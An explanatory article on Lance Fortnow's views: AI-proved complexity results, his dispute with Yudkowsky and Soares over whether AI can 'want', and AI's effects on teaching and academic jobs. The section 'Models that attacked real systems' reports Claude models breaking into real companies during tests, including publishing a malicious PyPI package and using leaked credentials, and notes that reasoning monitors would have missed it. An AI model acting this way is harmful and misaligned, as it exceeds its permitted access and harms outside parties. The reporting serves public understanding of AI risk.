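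The result does bear on his argument about techniques. Nondeterministic machines are allowed to guess a solution before checking it, and *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (2026) uses the result to simulate them faster than by trying every guess. No such simulation is possible with the oracle that hides a string, because finding the string takes about 2^n questions. So the simulation doesn't relativize, which means the models found an argument that gets past the barrier Fortnow cites. But they used it to build an algorithm, and a proof of P ≠ NP has to show that certain algorithms don't exist.

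Fortnow confidently predicted that no version of the new algorithm would ever beat conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL), the method behind practical satisfiability solvers. A CDCL solver guesses a value for a variable and follows the consequences. When it reaches a contradiction, it identifies the guesses that caused it and adds a clause that rules out that combination.

The evidence so far strongly supports him. Stefan Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that no algorithm of the type it studies gains anything on general 3-SAT below about 2^6000 variables, while the observable universe has about 2^266 atoms. Fortnow was talking about versions of this algorithm, and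 "never" would be too strong for one built on a different idea.

### VP ≠ VNP

On 23 November, Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, and OpenAI released its own about four hours later. Fortnow called VP ≠ VNP "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year".

The theorem is about two similar formulas. For a matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For an n × n matrix, both add up all the products that take one entry from each row and column, but the determinant gives half of them a minus sign. We can compute the determinant quickly by Gaussian elimination, a standard method for solving linear equations. Computing the permanent is as hard as counting the solutions to an NP problem.

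An algebraic circuit builds a polynomial by adding and multiplying variables and constants. VP contains the polynomials of moderate degree that small algebraic circuits can compute, including the determinant. VNP contains exponentially large sums of such polynomials, including the permanent. Anthropic's paper proves that circuits for the permanent need size at least 2^(Ω((log n)^(4/3))). Since n^c is 2^(c log n), this bound eventually exceeds every polynomial in n.

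Ketan Mulmuley and Milind Sohoni had built a research program to separate the determinant from the permanent using algebraic geometry, one of the approaches that Fortnow said in June had stalled. Anthropic's proof uses almost no algebraic geometry, which shows that when one approach stalls, another may still work. The proof splits the problem into two cases and settles one by diagonalization, a technique Fortnow had surveyed in 2000.

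Even so, Fortnow wrote that P versus NP remained "far out of reach", because algebraic circuits may be much weaker than ordinary ones. He noted that an algorithm that makes random choices can easily decide whether an algebraic circuit in VP computes anything other than the zero polynomial. The comparable problem for ordinary circuits, deciding whether one ever outputs true, is NP-complete, meaning as hard as any problem in NP, even when the circuit has only two layers.

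To see the difference, take 100 variables and join them all with AND. The result is true for only one of the 2^100 settings, so random settings will almost certainly miss it. Now multiply the same 100 variables as numbers, each chosen at random from 0 to 99,999. The product is zero only if one of them is zero, which happens about 0.1% of the time. The Schwartz-Zippel lemma extends this to any nonzero polynomial of degree d: if we choose the variables at random from a set of S numbers, the chance of getting zero is at most d/S. A polynomial can't hide the way the solution to a logical formula can. (This particular formula is easy to satisfy by inspection, but others hide their solutions much better.)

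The new theorem doesn't imply even the direct Boolean counterpart of VP ≠ VNP, which is weaker than the statement that NP has no polynomial-size circuits. Matrix multiplication is another example of the divide between algebraic and ordinary circuits. Later in November OpenAI proved that algebraic circuits need at least n^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions for it, but nobody has a matching bound for ordinary circuits.

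Other specialists distinguish VP versus VNP from P versus NP. 张 (2026) reports in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* that Tom Gur of Cambridge thought the VP≠VNP proof went far beyond the techniques mathematicians had, while Varun Kanade of Oxford said P versus NP still needs new methods.

### The two easier problems

In June Fortnow told ambitious readers to start with something "galactically simpler" than P ≠ NP, and predicted that they would fail at that too. He named two problems, and neither appears to have been solved.

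One was to show that BPP is in subexponential time. BPP contains the problems that polynomial-time algorithms can solve by making random choices, with a small chance of error. The proof of L = RL = BPL removes randomness only from algorithms with very little memory. OpenAI's October release did not include the stronger statement P = BPP, "surely not for lack of trying", as Aaronson put it. In November Chukhin and colleagues still counted it as an advantage that their theorem, unlike an earlier one, needs no unproved hypothesis about removing randomness.

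The other was to show that satisfiability has no quadratic-time algorithm. *Pushdown Reachability Requires N² Time on Multitape Turing Machines* (2026) reports little progress since 1995 in proving such limits. For some natural NP-complete problems, the known lower bound on Turing machines is n(log* n)^(1/4), where log* n is the number of times one must take the logarithm of n to reach 1. Even for inputs of length 2^65536, log* n is only 5, so the bound is about 1.5n. The paper proves a quadratic lower bound for the problem of determining which states a program with nested function calls can reach. That problem is in P, and the bound doesn't transfer to satisfiability.

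### Complexity theory in Lean

Fortnow also warned in June against looking for a proof of P ≠ NP through Lean. His doubts were about using Lean for complexity theory, whose proofs constantly refer to what machines can do in a given time. That month he couldn't get an AI to write a full Lean proof that P is closed under complement, which takes one line on paper (run the program and swap yes and no). He had been optimistic about Lean as a checker, and in Computational Complexity's *Our Days Are Numbered* (2025) he expected AI in the "near future" to translate well-written proofs into Lean, so that referees could concentrate on whether a result deserved publication.

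In September he suspected that complexity theory has a very large de Bruijn factor, the ratio of a formal proof's length to the length of the human-written proof. A reader reported factors of around 1,000 for some results that language models had helped formalize in Isabelle, a similar system. The reader concluded that the work was painful but possible.

In October Fortnow tried another approach, Alan Cobham's definition of polynomial time, which builds functions from a few simple operations without referring to a machine. But a recursion in Cobham's system can remove bits from only one string at a time. Fortnow needed four helper functions and a counter much longer than either string just to compare two strings bit by bit.

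OpenAI's Lean proof of L = RL = BPL made that post out of date before he published it, and Lean proofs of the ETH refutation and VP ≠ VNP followed within six weeks. Szeider checked OpenAI's Lean statement of the ETH result and found that it expressed the intended theorem, with a slightly weaker bound. Formalizing complexity theory may still be tedious, but AI can now do that work.

Fortnow also claimed in June that a proof of P ≠ NP would come from "the right intuitive approach, not a formalistic one". The November result is consistent with this. According to 张, Claude produced a mathematical proof of VP ≠ VNP, wrote it up as a paper and converted the argument into Lean for checking.

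## Does he think AI is dangerous, and what harm does he expect?

Fortnow thinks AI is dangerous mainly because of what people will do with it. He explained why in *Computers Don't Want* (Computational Complexity, 1 October 2025), a short response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that everyone on Earth will die if anyone uses anything like today's methods to build artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that would outdo every human at almost every mental task.

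Fortnow has "no doubt" that a crafty, sentient AI bent on destroying humanity could do so. But he objects to reasoning about AI as if it had agency, meaning preferences of its own that it acts to satisfy. He thinks of a computer as a Turing machine, which only follows simple instructions and has no wants. Rice's theorem means we can't always predict a program's behavior from its code, but he warns against taking our failure to understand a program as evidence that it has desires. If an AI seems to pursue goals, he writes, that is "a property of its training and not evidence of independent agency".

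As Fortnow reads the book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their third chapter that we can reason about AI as though it had wants, which he recognizes is a more careful position than "AI has desires". In later chapters, he says, they "go all in" and treat superintelligence as acting in its own interest. He thinks this "substitutes metaphor for mechanism".

### What Yudkowsky and Soares mean by "want"

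The online supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies (*Resources for Chapter 3*) defines an AI as wanting something if it behaves as though it does, whether or not it feels anything. Such an AI reliably steers the world toward certain outcomes, anticipates obstacles and adapts when circumstances change.

Yudkowsky and Soares's standard example is a chess program. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, quotes their description of Stockfish, which defends its pieces, lays traps and wins, and therefore "wants" to win. According to *Will AIs have human-like emotions?* (If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies), asking which move is most likely to win predicts such a program's next move better than imagining a human opponent or an unthinking automaton. Yudkowsky and Soares call treating it as an automaton "mechanomorphism". In *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*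 (If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies), they apply this idea to a popular version of the danger, in which an AI blindly carries on with its task until everyone is dead, never knowing that people wanted something else. They don't expect a superintelligence to be that ignorant.

They also say the wants come from training. A chess engine that protects its queen wins more games, so training for wins produces an engine that protects its queen. More generally, they say a mind "being trained to succeed" is also "being trained to want".

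Developers choose the training, but they have much less control over the result. In the 2025 Clearer Thinking interview *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?*, Soares describes AI systems as "grown rather than crafted". Programmers write the process that shapes a network, but when the network misbehaves, they can't find the responsible line of code and change it.

Soares compares this with evolution. Natural selection favored early humans who had more surviving children. An observer at the time could have thought that people cared about reproduction itself, or that they cared about other things that happened to lead to it. Both theories predicted that smarter humans would have more children, so watching them succeed couldn't show which was right. Much later, birth control showed that people cared about the other things. Soares argues that an AI's helpfulness in training is likewise no evidence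 about what it would pursue if it were much smarter. He thinks the odd cases are more informative, such as chatbots that encourage a user's delusions even though they can say, when asked, that they shouldn't.

In the book, a superintelligence that ended up pursuing something else would use the world's resources for that, and people would "die as a side effect". Fortnow agrees that a sentient, hostile AI could destroy humanity, but the AI in the book would not need to be sentient or hostile to do so.

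### Does Fortnow's objection answer them?

Fortnow's point that goal-directed behavior comes from training mostly doesn't answer Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. They agree with him, and they expect more of this behavior for that reason. Their argument also doesn't require AI to have real desires. Stockfish wins at chess whether or not it wants anything, and a superintelligence that reliably acted as though it wanted the world's resources would be just as dangerous without an inner life.

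Fortnow's point about instructions has a similar weakness. A computer running a neural network follows its instructions exactly, but those are instructions to multiply and add numbers, not to be helpful or to stop when a user objects. It can follow them all and still do something that neither its developer nor its user asked for.

One reader of the blog asked whether Fortnow thought human brains do something fundamentally different from computation. If they don't, computation can already produce agents that at least strongly appear to have desires. Another reader suggested that following instructions at a low level might count as agency at a higher one. To answer them, Fortnow would need to name a difference between brains and computers other than the simplicity of the parts, since a single neuron doesn't want anything either, and he doesn't name one in the post.

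Another reader brought up the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three ways to predict what something will do. With the physical stance, we predict from its physical makeup. With the design stance, we assume it does what its makers built it to do, as we would with an alarm clock. With the intentional stance, we treat it as an agent and ask what an agent with its beliefs and desires would do. The reader thought that Rice's theorem more or less rules out the physical stance for programs, and that sycophancy (a chatbot's tendency to flatter its users) and other "agent-like" behaviors are reasons to take the intentional stance.

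That uses Fortnow's own theorem against him, because the less we can predict from a program's code, the more we need some other way to predict what it will do. He didn't reply in the early comments on his October post. But three weeks later he came close to agreeing, when he wrote on Computational Complexity that, for the most part, all we can do to understand how neural networks work is look at their input and output.

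His objection that this is a metaphor still has some force, because a prediction that works in one setting can fail in another. Treating Stockfish as wanting to win predicts its chess moves very well. But it also predicts, wrongly, that Stockfish would try to stop its opponent from closing the program, when it searches only over chess moves. In the discussion under *Grokking the intentional stance*, a post on Dennett's idea, one participant concedes that the stance alone can't make the case for AI risk, which also requires a reason to think that the agent model will keep predicting well in situations unlike those in training.

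A comment on *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* raises a related doubt. A system may be good at finding the action that produces the most X without wanting X. One could test this by asking the same system how to get the most Y and seeing whether it still pushes toward X. A system that didn't would be a powerful tool with no goal of its own, which is close to how Fortnow pictures computers. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that companies are trying to build AI that succeeds at varied tasks in the real world, where it has far more room to act than a tool built for one game like chess.

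Kraus accepts the book's sense of "want" but rejects its conclusion. He points out that evolution had no engineers who could pause it, test the results and change course. He adds that a misaligned AI might fail to take over if other AI systems monitored it and laboratories had good security. He also doubts there will be a sharp break between AI weak enough to study safely and AI strong enough to kill everyone. These objections weaken the book's argument more than Fortnow's does, because they challenge steps the argument depends on.

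### Models that attacked real systems

An assessment that Anthropic published in September 2026 offers some evidence for each side. It is not Fortnow's evidence, and it appeared almost a year after his post. It covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into the systems of real companies or other outsiders during cybersecurity tests. In each test, a model was supposed to retrieve secret information from a fictional target. The instructions said that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

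In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 set out to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which programmers install most Python software. It needed an email address to do this, and a phone number to register one. It tried to use credentials for payment services and looked for cryptocurrency to pay for the number. When that failed, it found a free disposable email service that PyPI hadn't blocked. It then published three versions of the package, which 15 systems installed. One of those systems leaked credentials, which Claude used to get into a security company's database.

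In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described all this as a simulation. Anthropic reran the episode from various points and made it clearer that the systems were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

This is very close to what Yudkowsky and Soares mean by wanting. Nobody told the model to find a disposable email address. An observer could have predicted its general course better by asking what would get it closer to the secret than by asking what the test's designers had intended. Anthropic hadn't found a problem this severe when it tested the model before release, and afterwards it couldn't find a single root cause in the training. That fits Soares's description of systems that people grow without understanding them.

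Fortnow's side can point out that people set the goal. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between models and no attempts to evade oversight. People had asked for a cyberattack, turned off the usual cyber safeguards and wrongly believed the tests were sealed off. The models also responded, to varying degrees, to information about what people wanted. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise, partly because it shared a name with the fictional target. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

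So the incidents show a model pursuing an assigned goal very persistently, but they don't show that training gave a model a hostile or alien goal of its own, which the book's argument depends on. They also cast some doubt on Fortnow's view that the risks are manageable because AI lacks independent agency. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 test, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic also found that some of its new monitors, which read a model's reasoning, would have missed the original incident because the reasoning would have led them to classify the systems as simulated.

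### Misuse and misplaced trust

Fortnow worries more about how people will use AI, "whether through malicious misuse or misplaced trust". He calls these risks serious but thinks people can work to reduce them while continuing to develop AI, though he doesn't explain how in his post.

Misplaced trust is related to the question he dismisses. People trust a system too much when they expect it to behave better than it does, so they need a good way to predict its behavior. If treating a model as an agent gives better predictions, refusing to do so could lead to misplaced trust.

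Fortnow wrote on Computational Complexity in December 2026 that a practical algorithm for NP would speed up progress "without the angst of LLMs that might rise up against us". This was an aside in a post about P versus NP, and he didn't say whether he shared that angst.

One reader of *Computers Don't Want* was more concerned about mass unemployment. Fortnow has written about jobs too, mainly those in universities, where AI had already changed his work.

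### Teaching when AI can do the homework

In fall 2025, Fortnow taught an introductory course on the theory of computation for the first time since 2016. He wrote on the blog Computational Complexity that he could no longer come up with homework problems that undergraduates could solve and AI couldn't. He therefore gave credit for completed homework, right or wrong, so that students who wanted to try the problems themselves wouldn't feel they needed AI for full marks. He also replaced take-home exams, which he preferred, with supervised exams without electronics.

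Fortnow graded the midterms himself, but for fun he asked AI to grade a few, and its scores were similar to his. This is weak evidence about AI grading in general, since he tried only a few exams and gave no figures. Students mostly asked AI for help before going to his office hours, and he thought they had good reason to, because the latest models knew the material well.

That week ChatGPT had also sent him, without being asked, an intuitive explanation of Håstad's switching lemma, which he had struggled to explain to his adviser in 1985. He taught it in class. "At what point does the AI just take over?" he asked.

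Three weeks later, in Computational Complexity's *The Future of Teaching Assistants* (2025), he wrote about the graduate students who help run large courses. He recalled that in 2016 Ashok Goel of Georgia Tech used an AI system called Jill Watson to answer students' questions in an online forum. It handled administrative questions so well that most students were surprised to learn it was an AI, but Goel still needed people to answer questions about the course material. Fortnow wrote that by 2025 AI could answer those questions too, in nearly every undergraduate course, and could grade assignments and exams.

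He still saw work for human teaching assistants, who teach small classes, run labs and give students a personal connection that he thinks no computer could. The job also trains future academics and pays for graduate study, especially in the humanities and social sciences, where research grants are scarce. But with budgets tight, he asked how anyone could argue for as much support as in 2016.

He supported this with a study in which an AI tutor outperformed active learning in class. A reader objected that the study covered only two weeks of a Harvard course and left out homework, exams and projects. The reader expected students who use AI for most of that work to learn much less, and added that students seem to dislike having AI grade them. Fortnow's own course gives another reason for caution, because once homework no longer shows what students know, universities have to rely more on supervised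 exams, which need people to run them.

### Enrollment and academic jobs

Fortnow predicts the academic job market for theoretical computer scientists every fall. In 2024 he noted that many computer science graduates were struggling to find jobs in the field. He expected this to lead to fewer students and then fewer faculty positions. He thought these trends would start to show that year and accelerate quickly if the tech job market didn't recover.

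By October 2025 the market for graduates had become even harder, but some departments were still catching up on hiring. He predicted that this hiring "will soon slow" and told candidates to prepare for a difficult time. AI was only one of his reasons. He also wrote that universities were short of money, that the number of college-age Americans would soon fall because births had dropped around 2008, and that new visa rules threatened the supply of foreign students. Employers would also have to pay $100,000 for a new H-1B visa, which universities use to hire foreign faculty. He called computer science enrollment hard to predict, partly because departments were adding AI majors, but by December he reported that enrollment had dropped.

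"Rocky indeed," he wrote on Computational Complexity in November 2026. Jobs for graduates and undergraduate enrollment had both continued to decline, as he had expected in 2024. He thought this should have caused demand for professors to collapse, yet he was seeing quite a few departments advertise several positions at once. He suggested that deans might see a need for growth as departments created AI programs. His forecast of declining jobs and enrollment has held up better than his forecast for faculty hiring, though his evidence on hiring is anecdotal.

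He expects wealthy universities and state flagships to do most of the hiring in the coming year, with cuts or freezes at many others. The strongest candidates should still find good positions, and he thinks some may find it easier to get a job at a top university than at a middling one. He advises all candidates to discuss AI in their research and teaching statements. He isn't counting on universities to save money with AI, though his argument about teaching assistants a year earlier suggested one way they might.

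AI also makes it harder to choose among the candidates. In another post that November, Fortnow wrote that it would lead to more papers while making it less clear what each author had contributed, and that departments might reward good prompting and access to expensive models. Recommendation letters had become less helpful because many also seemed to be written by AI. AI could read applications more thoroughly than busy professors do and interview candidates about their research, but he suspected that departments would be uncomfortable with this.

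He recommended guidelines from a group of theory faculty under which each candidate could submit any number of papers from before July 2026 but at most three from then on. Candidates would also be tested more carefully on whether they understand their own recent work, for example by explaining it at a blackboard. Fortnow had long disliked the habit of counting papers, and wondered why it had taken AI to make the field put quality first.
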